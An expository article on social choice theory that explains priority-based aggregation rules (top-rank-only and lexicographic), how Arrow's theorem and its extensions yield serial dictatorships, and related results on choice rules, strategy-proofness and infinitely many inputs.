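# Aggregating rankings by priority: rules in which the highest-ranked input overrides the others

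## What does it mean for the highest-ranked input to override the others?

Social choice theory studies how to combine several rankings of the same options into one. The rankings might come from voters ordering candidates, doctors ordering treatments, or the separate criteria a buyer applies to a list of flats. Most familiar methods count or average, giving each voter one vote or each criterion a weight. A priority rule instead ranks the voters, doctors or criteria themselves, and the highest-ranked one overrides all the others.

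Olympic medal tables usually follow such a rule. They rank countries by gold medals, use silver medals only to break ties on gold, and use bronze medals only to break ties on both, so a country with one more gold than another ranks higher no matter how many silvers the other has.

### Rankings of options and rankings of inputs

An *input* is anything that supplies a ranking. Each input's ranking is a *weak order*, meaning that it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options x and y, it ranks x at least as high as y, y at least as high as x, or both. If both hold, x and y are tied, which is usually interpreted as indifference. The ranking is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x ranks at least as high as z.

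A *profile* is the list of rankings that the inputs supply on one occasion, and an *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into a single ranking. In this framework, which comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, the search for a rule starts before anyone knows the rankings, so the rule needs an answer for every profile that could arise (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). Three options have 13 possible weak orders (rankings that allow ties), so three inputs can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

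Arrow's inputs were people with preferences, but the definitions allow other kinds of input. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) use experts or mathematical models as inputs. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* applies the same kind of ranking to beliefs, so an input can also be a source of information.

The *priority order* is a ranking of the inputs themselves, such as the advisers who each rank the options. Both kinds of ranking may contain ties. In an example from *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics* (Velázquez-Quesada, 2017), four friends are choosing a film. Each friend has a preference order over the films and a reliability order over the friends, including himself or herself. After hearing what everyone prefers, each friend revises his or her preferences according to that reliability order. The priority order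 stays the same when the input rankings change. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), a survey of rules for social evaluation, describes the hierarchy as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the information that the rule processes.

A priority order may put two inputs in the same place, which raises problems of its own. For now the order is strict.

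### The two main rules

Suppose three advisers, P, Q and R, rank three options. P finds a and b equally good, and both better than c. Q ranks b first, then c, then a. R ranks c first, then a, then b.

Pairwise majority voting does not produce a weak order here. Q and R put c above a, and P and Q put b above c, so transitivity requires b to be above a. But a and b tie, with one vote each way and one abstention. This failure is similar to, but milder than, the voting cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

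A priority order avoids the problem. Let it be P, then Q, then R.

Under the *top-rank-only rule*, the group adopts the ranking of its highest-ranked member, ties included. For P, Q and R, the outcome is P's ranking, in which a and b are tied above c. Bajgiran and Owhadi define the rule for every finite group of experts. If A is a group and M(A) is its highest-ranked member, then the group's output f(A) equals f(M(A)). If several members share the highest rank, the output depends only on their rankings.

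Under the *lexicographic rule*, the highest-ranked input decides every pair on which it has a strict preference, the next does the same for the pairs still tied, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words this way, letter by letter. Formally, x ranks strictly above y in the outcome if some input strictly prefers x to y and every higher-priority input is indifferent between them. Two options tie only if every input is indifferent between them. For the three advisers, P ranks a and b equally, above c, and Q breaks the tie in favour of b, so the outcome is b, then a, then c. R's ranking has no effect because no ties remain after Q.

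Unlike majority voting, breaking ties one pair at a time cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the outcome ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. If every input ranks the three options equally, then x and z tie. Otherwise, take the highest-ranked input that does not rank all three equally. Every input above it does, so its strict preferences among x, y and z carry over to the outcome. It cannot strictly prefer y to x or z to y, because the outcome would then do so too, contrary to our assumption. It therefore ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, with at least one of these strict, so it strictly prefers x to z, and so does the outcome.

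The difference between the rules shows up again when an adviser leaves.

| Advisers present | Top-rank-only rule | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | a and b tied, then c | b, a, c |
| Q, R | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| P, R | a and b tied, then c | a, b, c |
| P, Q | a and b tied, then c | b, a, c |

If P is removed, Q's ranking determines the result under both rules. Option a falls to the bottom, from first place under the top-rank-only rule and from second under the lexicographic rule, even though Q's and R's rankings haven't changed. P had been overriding most of Q's ranking. If Q is removed instead, the top-rank-only result stays the same, but the lexicographic result reverses a and b because R now breaks P's tie between them.

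The table also shows that, with all three advisers present, the priority orders P, Q, R and P, R, Q give the same outcome under the top-rank-only rule on all 2,197 profiles. The places below the top matter to that rule only if the group can shrink. Under the lexicographic rule, they matter even for a fixed group. D'Aspremont and Gevers count n! such rules for n individuals, one for each priority order, so there are six for three advisers.

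### Dictators, independence and unanimity

In both rules P is a *dictator* in the technical sense, meaning an input whose strict preferences the outcome always follows. Other inputs can matter only where the dictator is indifferent. The term refers to this pattern of agreement and doesn't imply power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits closest. The committee votes by majority, and Zelig counts as its dictator because he is always in the majority. This is possible only because the profiles that can occur are limited to those in which he agrees with another member. If every profile is possible, there are some in which the dictator disagrees with everybody else and the outcome still follows the dictator.

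When the inputs are voters, the lexicographic rule with a strict priority order is also called *serial dictatorship*. In *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Nebel (2023) uses *strong dictatorship* for the top-rank-only rule with a single input at the top. Under this rule, the outcome ranks x at least as high as y exactly when one particular individual does.

The definition of a dictator doesn't specify what happens when the dictator is indifferent. Arrow remarked that the dictator would presumably "leave the choice up to some or all of the other members". Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, work out which ways of doing this satisfy Arrow's conditions. In their example, a company ranks four alternatives, and the chief executive's strict preferences always prevail. If she is indifferent between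 x and y, a junior executive decides, and if he is indifferent too, x goes first by default. If she is indifferent between z and w, the rest of the staff take a majority vote. The chain of command can therefore differ from pair to pair, but the chief executive cannot hand the pairs x and y, y and z, and x and z to three different people, since one may choose x over y, another y over z, and the third z over x. The lexicographic rule uses the same chain for all pairs, which is why the transitivity argument above works.

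*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the outcome's ranking of x and y depend only on how the inputs rank x and y. Both priority rules satisfy it. To compare a and b, the top-rank-only rule uses only P's ranking of the pair. The lexicographic rule also starts with P's ranking of the pair, but uses Q's if P ties them, and R's if Q ties them too.

A rule can give someone special standing and still violate IIA. Velázquez-Quesada mentions one in which a person moves the favourites of her most trusted adviser to the top and keeps her own order for the rest. Suppose R uses this rule and Q is R's most trusted adviser. R ranks c above both a and b, and Q's favourite is b, so the result is b, c, a. Now suppose Q's ranking changes to a, b, c. Option a moves to the top, and R's own order puts c above b, so the result is a, c, b. Options b and c have changed places, although Q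 still prefers b to c and R still prefers c to b.

Unanimity conditions vary in strength. *Weak Pareto* requires that if every input strictly prefers x to y, the outcome does too. *Pareto for weak preference* requires that if every input finds x at least as good as y, so does the outcome. *Strong Pareto* adds to Pareto for weak preference that the outcome's preference must be strict if at least one input's is. Suzumura (2001), in *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell*, calls this "full Pareto" and uses "strong Pareto" for a condition that covers only the cases where someone's preference is strict. He also proves that the versions are equivalent under several mild conditions, one of which is that a divisible good such as money can compensate people for a change. A bare list of options a, b and c contains no such good, so the versions are not equivalent here.

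In the original profile, the three advisers don't agree about any pair, so none of the conditions constrains the outcome. Now suppose R adopts Q's ranking of b, then c, then a. Each priority rule gives the same outcome as before. All three advisers now strictly prefer b to c, and both outcomes rank b above c, as weak Pareto requires. All three also find b at least as good as a, and neither outcome ranks a above b, so both satisfy Pareto for weak preference. But Q and R strictly prefer b to a while P is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires b to rank strictly above a. The lexicographic rule ranks b above a, but the top-rank-only rule leaves them tied and so fails strong Pareto.

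These results hold beyond the example. If every input ranks x strictly above y, so does the top input, and the outcome follows it under either rule. The top-rank-only outcome is identical to the top input, so if every input ranks x at least as high as y, the outcome does too. The lexicographic rule satisfies strong Pareto because, if every input ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks it strictly higher, the highest-ranked input that does not tie them must put x first, and that input decides the pair.

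Whether failing strong Pareto counts against the top-rank-only rule depends on what P's tie means. If P has studied a and b and concluded that they are equally good, letting Q break the tie departs from giving P priority. If P has no opinion, ignoring Q and R discards the only information available. A weak order cannot represent this distinction, because completeness rules out abstaining. Velázquez-Quesada's model drops completeness partly for this reason, so a person can find two options either equally good or incomparable.

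### Priority among positions and among issues

Some rules that look like priority rules rank something other than inputs. The best known is *leximin*, which compares two states of society by how the worst-off person fares in each, then, if those levels are equal, by how the second worst-off fares, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers define it by sorting the individuals' welfare levels in each state from lowest to highest and applying the lexicographic rule to the sorted lists. Leximin therefore gives priority to a position in the list, which different people can occupy. Suppose Ann has 1 and Ben has 5 in state x, while Ann has 4 and Ben has 2 in state y. Leximin prefers y because the worst-off person has 2 there (Ben) and only 1 in x (Ann). If Ann and Ben swapped levels in both states, leximin would still prefer y, although Ann would now prefer x, so neither person has priority as an individual.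 Leximin also requires comparing Ann's level with Ben's. A priority order over inputs doesn't, because it never weighs one input's satisfaction against another's.

Priority can also belong to questions. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, studies groups that accept or reject connected propositions in a fixed order, where each decision must respect the earlier ones. In his courtroom example, jurors decide whether the defendant broke the contract and whether the contract was valid, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. Suppose one juror says yes to both questions, another says yes only to the breach, and the third says yes only to the validity. A majority says yes to each question, so the jury finds the defendant liable, although two of the three jurors think otherwise. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the order in which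 the jury takes the questions. No juror outranks another, because the jury decides each question by majority vote.

So far we have assumed the priority order P, Q, R. We still need to explain how a priority order can arise when nobody chooses one, as in Arrow's theorem, whose conditions guarantee a dictator. We also need to explain what happens to such an order under different conditions about agreement, whether among all the inputs or between groups that merge.

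## Why do Arrow's conditions produce a ranking of the voters?

Arrow wrote down conditions that a method of combining preferences might have to meet, and asked which methods meet them all. He was not trying to rank voters. His theorem for weak orders applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of inputs. If a rule turns every possible profile of weak orders into a weak order and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, then one of the inputs is a dictator. Arrow's own list of conditions also bans dictators, so no rule meets them all, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and most other accounts call the theorem an impossibility result.

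The dictator in Arrow's theorem comes first in a priority order of the voters. The theorem doesn't determine who comes second, or whether anyone does. Applying the theorem again to the remaining voters can determine this, but only if the unanimity condition is strong enough for the theorem to apply to them.

### From the whole group to one dictator

The usual proof uses decisive sets. A set of inputs is *decisive* if the outcome always follows the strict preferences its members share, whatever the other inputs are. Weak Pareto means that the set of all inputs is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller decisive set.

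The proof starts by showing that a group able to decide one pair of options against united opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the outcome puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let the members of G rank x first, then y, then a third option z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The outcome puts x above y by assumption and y above z by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it puts x above z. This holds however the inputs outside G rank x against z, including as a tie. IIA therefore implies that the outcome puts x above z whenever all of G's members do.

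A mirror-image profile replaces x, the other member of the pair, with z. Suppose everyone in G ranks z first, then x, then y, and everyone else puts x below both z and y. Weak Pareto puts z above x, and G's win puts x above y, so the output ranks z above y, as G does. Alternating the two moves takes G from x over y to x over z, y over z, y over x, z over x, z over y, and back to x over y, this time without any assumption about the other inputs. If there are more than three options, the same moves extend the result to the rest, so G is decisive. *Serial Dictatorship with Infinitely Many Agents* (Takayama and Yokotani, 2014) uses moves of this kind in a proof that allows ties throughout.

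Next, take a decisive set with at least two members and split it into two non-empty parts, A and B. Give the inputs these rankings, which are the ones that produce Condorcet's voting cycle:

| Inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of A | x, y, z |
| Members of B | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

All members of A and B prefer y to z, so the outcome puts y above z. The outcome is complete, so it either puts y above x or ranks x at least as high as y. If it puts y above x, then B is decisive, because only the members of B prefer y to x. If it ranks x at least as high as y, then x is also above z, and A is decisive, because only the members of A prefer x to z. Either way, one of the two parts is decisive. Because the number of inputs is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a single input, the dictator. With infinitely many inputs, the splitting may never end.

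Eisermann (2018) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Arrovian Juntas*. He shows that the overlap of any two decisive sets is itself decisive, so a finite group has a smallest decisive set. He also shows that each member of this set can veto any ranking of a pair that contradicts their own. If the set had two members, they could disagree about x and y, and one would veto x over y while the other vetoed y over x. A complete outcome has to rank the pair, so the set has only one member.

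Each of Arrow's conditions matters to the result. For instance, the proof needs the profile in the table, which cannot occur if the options lie along a line, like the temperatures of a pot of porridge, and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Of any three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, whereas in the table each option comes last for someone. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting with such preferences always yields a weak order if the number of voters is odd. Without IIA, we can use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks no higher than it, and adds up the points. As Mori (2026) points out in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, the Borda count satisfies weak Pareto and treats all voters alike.

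### What the theorem leaves open

If rankings can't contain ties, Arrow's theorem fully determines which rules are possible. The outcome must copy the dictator, and copying any one input satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, so n inputs allow exactly n rules. If ties are allowed, the theorem doesn't determine how the outcome ranks pairs that the dictator ties. In the advisers' profile, P ties a and b, so with P as dictator the outcome could still rank a above b, rank b above a, or tie them.

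Arrow's conditions restrict the outcome even on pairs that the dictator ties. Mossel and Tamuz construct two rules for two voters and three options that have a dictator and still violate the conditions. In one of them, if both voters tie all three options, so does the outcome. If voter 1 ties all three and voter 2 ranks them in any other way, the outcome ties x and y and puts z below. Suppose both voters start by tying everything, and voter 2 then moves x to the top, leaving y and z tied. Both voters still tie y and z, but the outcome changes from tying them to putting y above z. The rule therefore violates IIA, although it has a dictator and satisfies weak Pareto.

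Their other rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto but can fail to produce a ranking. When voter 1 ties two options, they tie in the outcome if voter 2 also ties them. If voter 2 has a strict preference between them, the outcome is the same whichever one voter 2 prefers: x over y, y over z, and z over x. So when voter 1 ties all three options and voter 2 ties none of them, the outcome is a cycle.

The second rule shows why transitivity is hard to secure. IIA lets a rule treat each pair of options separately. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) therefore defines a rule that satisfies IIA as a list of functions, one for each pair, each with three possible results (one option above, the other above, or a tie). The cycle appears only when the results of three functions are combined, even though no function is faulty on its own.

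### Finding the next dictator

If we assume strong Pareto, we can also find out who decides when the dictator is indifferent. Suppose a rule for n inputs satisfies strong Pareto and IIA. Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, so by Arrow's theorem the rule has a dictator, P.

When P is indifferent among all the options, the rule takes the rankings of the other n − 1 inputs and returns a weak order, so it acts as an aggregation rule for a group without P. This smaller rule covers every profile of the remaining inputs, and it satisfies IIA because the full rule does. It also satisfies strong Pareto. If all the others find x at least as good as y, then everybody does, since P ties them, so the outcome must rank x at least as high as y, and strictly higher if any of the others strictly prefers x. Arrow's theorem therefore applies again and gives the smaller rule its own dictator, Q. Repeating the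 argument with both P and Q indifferent gives a third dictator, and so on until only one input is left, whose ranking the outcome must copy.

The argument so far gives Q power only when P ties all the options, but P will more often tie some and rank others. Suppose P ranks c first and ties a and b below it, and consider a second profile in which P ties all three options and the other inputs' rankings are the same. Each input ranks a against b the same way in both profiles, so IIA requires the outcome to rank them the same way in both. If Q strictly prefers one of the two, Q decides the pair in the second profile, and therefore also in the first. The same argument applies to every input below Q, and the result is the lexicographic rule with a strict priority order.

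IIA prevents the order of the voters after P from depending on what P thinks of other options. For example, a rule could let Q break P's ties if P ranks c strictly first and let R break them otherwise, with the remaining voter settling any ties left. This rule always gives a weak order and satisfies strong Pareto, but it violates IIA. If P is indifferent between a and b and moves c from first place to last, the decision between a and b passes from Q to R, although nobody has changed their view of a and b. In *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, Man and Takayama (2012) define serial dictatorship as having one order of individuals for all profiles, which excludes such rules. They find each successive dictator as here, by making all the earlier ones indifferent, though their theorem concerns rules that choose options instead of ranking them.

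Eisermann remarks that the published literature had left the full classification of rules satisfying Arrow's conditions implicit, and that for complete rankings it follows from applying Arrow's theorem repeatedly. Takayama and Yokotani credit a similar, earlier result, a "theorem of serial dictators", to Grether and Plott in 1982, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton in 2001, and Eraslan and McLennan in 2004.

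### How far down the ranking reaches

The induction works because strong Pareto still holds for the remaining inputs when P is indifferent. Weak Pareto doesn't carry over, because it applies only when every input, including P, strictly prefers x to y. If P is indifferent, weak Pareto allows the outcome to put y above x even when all the remaining inputs prefer x to y.

Mossel and Tamuz prove that, under weak Pareto, any rule that satisfies IIA may settle the dictator's ties, even one that violates every Pareto condition. They call these rules "clerical-dictatorial". Each contains a *cleric*, a fixed weak order of the options that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Options that the cleric ranks apart stay in that order, and options that it ties form a block. In a block of three or more, either all the options are always tied, or one of the remaining voters acts as dictator over the block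 and another clerical-dictatorial rule settles that voter's ties. The outcome may follow this voter's ranking or reverse it. In a block of two, the outcome can be any function of the remaining voters' preferences between them, because two options can't form a cycle.

This explains how the company with an indifferent chief executive could use a majority vote for one pair of alternatives and a junior executive for another. The chief executive might put x and y in a block above z and w. The staff can then vote on z and w without affecting the rest of the ranking, because no other alternative is in that block. If all four were in one block, the vote would be impossible. Weak Pareto also does little to protect the people below the chief executive. The company could reverse the junior executive's preferences whenever the chief executive is indifferent and still satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

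Pareto for weak preference rules out settling P's ties by reversing Q or by using a fixed order of the options. If P ties x and y and everyone else finds x at least as good as y, the condition applies, and the outcome must rank x at least as high as y. Reversing Q could violate this. A fixed order fails when every input ties x and y, because the condition then applies in both directions and requires a tie.

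It also forces the rule to treat all pairs alike. Suppose everyone ties option b with another option, b′. The outcome must tie them too, so it ranks a against b′ exactly as it ranks a against b. By IIA, any pattern of views about a and b therefore gives the same result as the same pattern about a and b′. Swapping one option at a time extends this to every pair, so the ranking of the voters must be the same for all pairs.

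Pareto for weak preference survives when P becomes indifferent, but Arrow's theorem needs weak Pareto. The weak-preference version doesn't imply it, because a rule that ties all options in every profile satisfies the first and violates the second. That rule is the only exception. Suppose the outcome puts a strictly above b in some profile. If everyone then puts a third option, c, above both without changing their view of a and b, the outcome ranks c at least as high as a, and a above b, so it ranks c above b. Hence the outcome ranks c above b whenever everyone strictly prefers c to b. Similar steps extend this to the other pairs. For example, if everyone ranks d above c and c above b, the outcome ranks d at least as high as c, and c above b, so it ranks d above b.

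At every stage of the induction, the rule for the remaining inputs therefore either satisfies weak Pareto, and so has a dictator by Arrow's theorem, or ties everything, so that none of those inputs has any influence. Eisermann's theorem states that if a rule satisfies IIA and Pareto for weak preference, there is a unique sequence of inputs, possibly shorter than the full list, in which each input decides the pairs that all earlier ones tie. Pairs that the whole sequence ties stay tied. The sequence is unique because two dictators at the same stage would disagree in some profile.

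For a fixed group with a single highest-ranked member, the sequence stops after one input under the top-rank-only rule and includes everyone under the lexicographic rule. Other rules fall in between, such as one that uses P, then Q, and never R.

Strong Pareto requires the sequence to include every voter. If it omitted a voter R, the outcome would tie x and y when R strictly prefers x to y and everyone else is indifferent, which strong Pareto forbids. That leaves only the n! lexicographic rules. Eisermann also favors including everyone for a practical reason, because a rule that never consults R gives R no reason to report his or her preferences truthfully.

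### Counting the rules

The difference between these conditions is large even with two voters and three options, the smallest interesting case. IIA alone allows any function for each of the three pairs. Two voters can hold nine combinations of views about a pair, and a function assigns one of three results to each, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 functions per pair and about 7.6 trillion ways to choose one for each pair. By Mossel and Tamuz's formulas, only 118,825 of these always produce a weak order.

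Adding weak Pareto leaves 366. One of the two voters must be the dictator, and the other's views then enter through a rule that satisfies IIA for one voter and three options. There are 183 such rules, and 2 × 183 = 366. Suppose P is the dictator. Then the 183 ways of settling P's ties, with Q as the only remaining voter, are these:

- In 6 of them, a fixed strict order of the three options settles all of P's ties, and Q has no influence.
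- In 150, one option has a fixed place above or below the other two, and Q's view of the remaining pair determines how they rank. There are 6 ways to set this up, and 25 functions of Q's view for each. (Q can have three views, so there are 27 functions, but two of them are constant strict rankings that the first group already includes.)
- In 26, Q acts as a dictator over P's ties. The outcome either follows Q's ranking or reverses it, and one of the 13 weak orders of the options breaks any ties that Q leaves.
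- In the last one, all of P's ties remain.

Pareto for weak preference eliminates nearly all of these. Among the rules that do not always tie the options, it leaves only four: P alone, Q alone, P then Q, and Q then P. Strong Pareto leaves only the last two.

| Conditions on the rule | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|
| IIA alone | 118,825 | about 46 trillion |
| IIA and weak Pareto | 366 | 356,475 |
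| IIA and Pareto for weak preference, not counting the rule that ties everything | 4 | 15 |
| IIA and strong Pareto | 2 | 6 |

The figures for weak Pareto also grow with the number of options, and the formulas give 10,082 rules for two voters and four options. The last two rows stay the same however many options there are, because those rules are sequences of voters. Most of the rules in the second row are odd, like the ones that reverse Q, and nobody is likely to propose them. But anyone who wants to argue from Arrow's theorem to a full ranking of the voters still has to defend more than weak Pareto.

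### Is this dictatorship under another name?

One objection to a priority order is that it amounts to a dictatorship. Mossel and Tamuz accept that one could regard all the rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions as undesirable voting systems, because they are so far from egalitarian. These rules violate *anonymity*, the condition that the outcome stays the same if the inputs exchange rankings among themselves. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study groups that judge several connected quantities, such as productivity, employment and GDP. They consider anonymity too plausible and undemanding to give up easily. They find independence easier to question, since people's estimates of productivity and employment seem relevant to the group's estimate of GDP. Applied to Arrow's theorem, this suggests dropping IIA and keeping the voters equal.

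Adding lower-ranked voters does little to answer the objection. If P, Q and R, in that order of priority, rank three options under the lexicographic rule, only 3 of the 13 weak orders available to each voter tie any given pair. Of the 2,197 possible profiles, P therefore decides the pair in 1,690, Q in 390 and R in 90, and in the remaining 27 all three are indifferent between the two options. Real profiles are not equally likely, and voters who are indifferent more often leave more decisions to those below them. But if nobody ever ties two options, Q and R have no influence. When voters have equal claims, the objection seems to me correct.

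Mori's paper shows that conditions other than Arrow's also conflict with anonymity. The top-rank-only rule with a strict order, which Mori calls a "hierarchical dictatorship", satisfies weak Pareto and treats all options alike. It is also immune to gerrymandering, meaning that if one divides the voters into districts, combines the rankings within each district and then combines the districts' results, the outcome does not depend on the boundaries. It violates only Mori's fourth condition, anonymity, and no rule satisfies all four if there are at least four options and an infinite supply of potential voters.

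The reply to the objection is that inputs need not be equals, or people. Mossel and Tamuz suggest reading the rules as descriptions of hierarchical organisations, in which priority belongs to an office and not to the person who holds it. If the chief executive and a junior executive exchanged rankings, one would expect the company's decision to change, so anonymity is not a reasonable requirement there. Similarly, a doctor who compares treatments by survival first and cost second has no reason to want a rule that gives the same answer when the two rankings are swapped. Dietrich and List also include databases and AI agents among the sources people may want to combine, and these may differ in reliability.

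This reply defends having a hierarchy, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy should satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Mossel and Tamuz say there is no reason to assume that an organisation's decisions should be transitive, let alone satisfy IIA, and they offer the comparison as a way of looking at their theorem, not as advice on how to design a company.

Arrow's theorem is also harder to apply to criteria, because it assumes that every input could rank the options in any way, and many criteria can't. If each criterion only passes or fails an option, a buyer can rank the options by the number of criteria they pass. This rule always gives a weak order and satisfies weak Pareto. It also satisfies IIA, because the difference between two options' totals depends only on the criteria that pass one and fail the other. With two or more criteria, it has no dictator. Such a buyer therefore can't use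 Arrow's theorem to justify putting one criterion first.

If the criteria can rank the options in any way, the theorem and its extension give a buyer who accepts IIA and strong Pareto a reason to use some priority order. They give no reason to prefer one order to another, since all n! orders satisfy the conditions equally well. Eisermann calls the arbitrary choice of the order the only unfair thing about these rules, which is a serious complaint if the inputs are voters. If they are criteria, the choice need not be arbitrary, but it has to be justified by what the criteria measure.

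## Do the results hold for rules that only pick winners, and for infinitely many inputs?

Every rule so far has turned a finite group's profile into a full ranking. Many decisions, such as elections and hiring, only require a winner, but Arrow's dictator remains even under this weaker requirement. The argument that shrinks a decisive set to one person depends on the group being finite. Allowing infinitely many inputs can remove the dictator, although much of the priority order remains.

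### Choosing winners

A *choice rule* takes a profile and a set of available options, and returns one or more winners from that set. Man and Takayama impose three conditions on such rules, for a finite group and at least three options:

- *Strong unanimity*: an option wins alone if every input finds it at least as good as each of the other available options, and for each of those others some input strictly prefers it.
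- *Independence of infeasible alternatives*: the winners depend only on how the inputs rank the available options.
- *Independence of losing alternatives*: if any winners from the full set of options are available, then they, and no others, win from the smaller set.

The two independence conditions are easy to confuse. Suppose nine voters use plurality voting, each voting for their favourite candidate on the ballot. Four rank the candidates a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a, so a wins. If c withdraws, c's two supporters switch to b, who then wins by five votes to four. Plurality satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives, because only the rankings of candidates on the ballot count, but it violates independence of losing alternatives, because removing the loser c changes the winner. Man and Takayama point out that Arrow's formal definition of IIA corresponds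 to independence of infeasible alternatives, while one of his illustrations, in which a candidate dies, concerns losing alternatives.

They prove that only serial dictatorships satisfy all three conditions. Under these rules, the highest-ranked voter keeps his or her favourites among the available options, the next voter keeps his or her favourites among those, and so on down the list. If several options remain, a fixed ranking, which may itself contain ties, decides among them. Strong unanimity allows this last step because it doesn't apply when everyone is indifferent.

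The proof starts with profiles in which the voters who aren't indifferent among all the options have only two favourites between them, x and y. No third option z can win from the full set in such a profile. Suppose z did. Take the voters whose only favourite is y, and move x up to just below y in their rankings. Everyone who isn't indifferent among all the options now strictly prefers x to z, so z can't win. Nobody's ranking of y against z has changed, so z is still a winner from that pair, and therefore y can't win from the full set either. That leaves x as the only winner. If we instead move y up to just below x for the voters whose only favourite is x, the same reasoning makes y the only winner. But neither change affects how anyone ranks x against y, so the pair must have the same winner in both cases, which is a contradiction.

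Suppose each voter has one of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle (x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y), with any other options below, and x is among the winners. Let S be the voters who rank x first. Now change the profile so that everyone outside S has z as sole favourite and ranks x and y in any way. Nobody's view of x against z has changed, so x is still a winner from that pair. Only x and z can now win from the full set, so x must be among the winners and y can't be. Hence x alone wins from the pair x and y, whatever the voters outside S think of the two. Similar steps extend the power of S to every set of options. Repeatedly splitting S then narrows it to one voter, as in Arrow's theorem, and making that voter indifferent identifies the next voter in the priority order.

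### Older theorems as special cases

Arrow's theorem follows from this one if we define the winners from any set as the options the group ranks highest in it. If the ranking rule satisfies strong Pareto and IIA, this choice rule satisfies all three conditions and is therefore a serial dictatorship. Applying the choice rule to pairs of options recovers the group's ranking.

The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose only from the full set. It assumes a form of strong Pareto and *monotonicity*, which requires a winner to keep winning if no voter lowers it relative to any other option. Man and Takayama extend such a rule to smaller sets. To choose from a set Y, they move the options in Y to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping their order, and apply the original rule. Monotonicity then gives independence of infeasible alternatives, because reordering the options at the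 bottom doesn't change the winner. The extended rule also satisfies the other two conditions, so it is a serial dictatorship.

The same construction works for elections that candidates can leave. In the plurality example, if c prefers b to a, c does better by withdrawing. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, prove that under every non-dictatorial procedure that respects unanimity, some candidate can change the result by entering or leaving, even though that candidate doesn't win.

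*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark 2001) connects choice rules to candidate stability. A procedure is *candidate stable* if no candidate would rather withdraw when all the others run. Suppose candidates can't vote and each ranks himself or herself first. Then candidate stability means that a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner. If it did, the loser might prefer the new winner, since the procedure ignores the loser's preferences and gives the same results whatever they are. This condition is independence of losing alternatives for ballots with one name missing. The conclusion is therefore only that one voter determines the result when at most one candidate withdraws.

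If candidates can vote, the unanimity condition has to ignore their votes for themselves. The dictator then can't be a candidate, because a candidate with that power would win even if all the other voters agreed on another candidate. If every voter is a candidate, no procedure meets the conditions.

These results assume strict preferences and a single winner, so they establish a dictator but no order of priority among the other voters. *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* (Eraslan and McLennan 2004) allows several winners and indifferent voters, though candidates must still rank themselves strictly first. Its stability condition is that a withdrawal removes the candidate from the set of winners and leaves the other winners in place, unless the candidate was the only winner. With at least three candidates and a weak form of unanimity, this condition implies a full serial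 dictatorship.

### Why nobody gains by misreporting

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a better winner by reporting a false ranking. Serial dictatorship has this property if the final tie-break is strict, so that exactly one option wins. When a voter's turn comes, the voters above have narrowed the options to some set, and nothing this voter reports can change that set. A truthful report narrows it further to the voter's favourites in the set, so one of them wins. A false report can at best make another of those favourites win.

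The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a partial converse. If there are finitely many voters with strict preferences and at least three options, each of which can win, then a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator. Man and Takayama derive this from their own theorem, using the fact that such a rule satisfies monotonicity and strong Pareto.

If voters can be indifferent, a strategy-proof rule needn't be a serial dictatorship. In an example that Man and Takayama credit to Salvador Barberà, voter 1 keeps his or her favourites among x, y and z. If z is one of them, voter 2 chooses among them; otherwise voter 3 does. Alphabetical order breaks any remaining ties. Nobody gains by lying, because voter 1 always gets a favourite and the other two can't affect who chooses next. Suppose voter 1 ties all three options, voter 2 ties y and z above x, and voter 3 ranks them z, y, x. Voter 2 chooses, and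 alphabetical order gives y, although z is just as good for voters 1 and 2 and better for voter 3. Strategy-proofness therefore doesn't fix the order of the voters below the dictator, whereas strong unanimity and the independence conditions do.

### When a priority order has no first member

Economists often model very large groups as infinite, and the inputs needn't be people. They could be the years 1, 2, 3 and so on of a project that never ends, with the options ranked for each year by how well things go in that year. A lexicographic rule that puts earlier years first works as usual, because it ranks two options by the earliest year in which one does better than the other.

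Now suppose later years override earlier ones, and x is better than y in every year. The rule ranks x above y only if x is better in some year and the two are equally good in all later years. No such year exists, because every year is followed by another in which x is better. So the rule can't rank x above y, even though x is better in every year.

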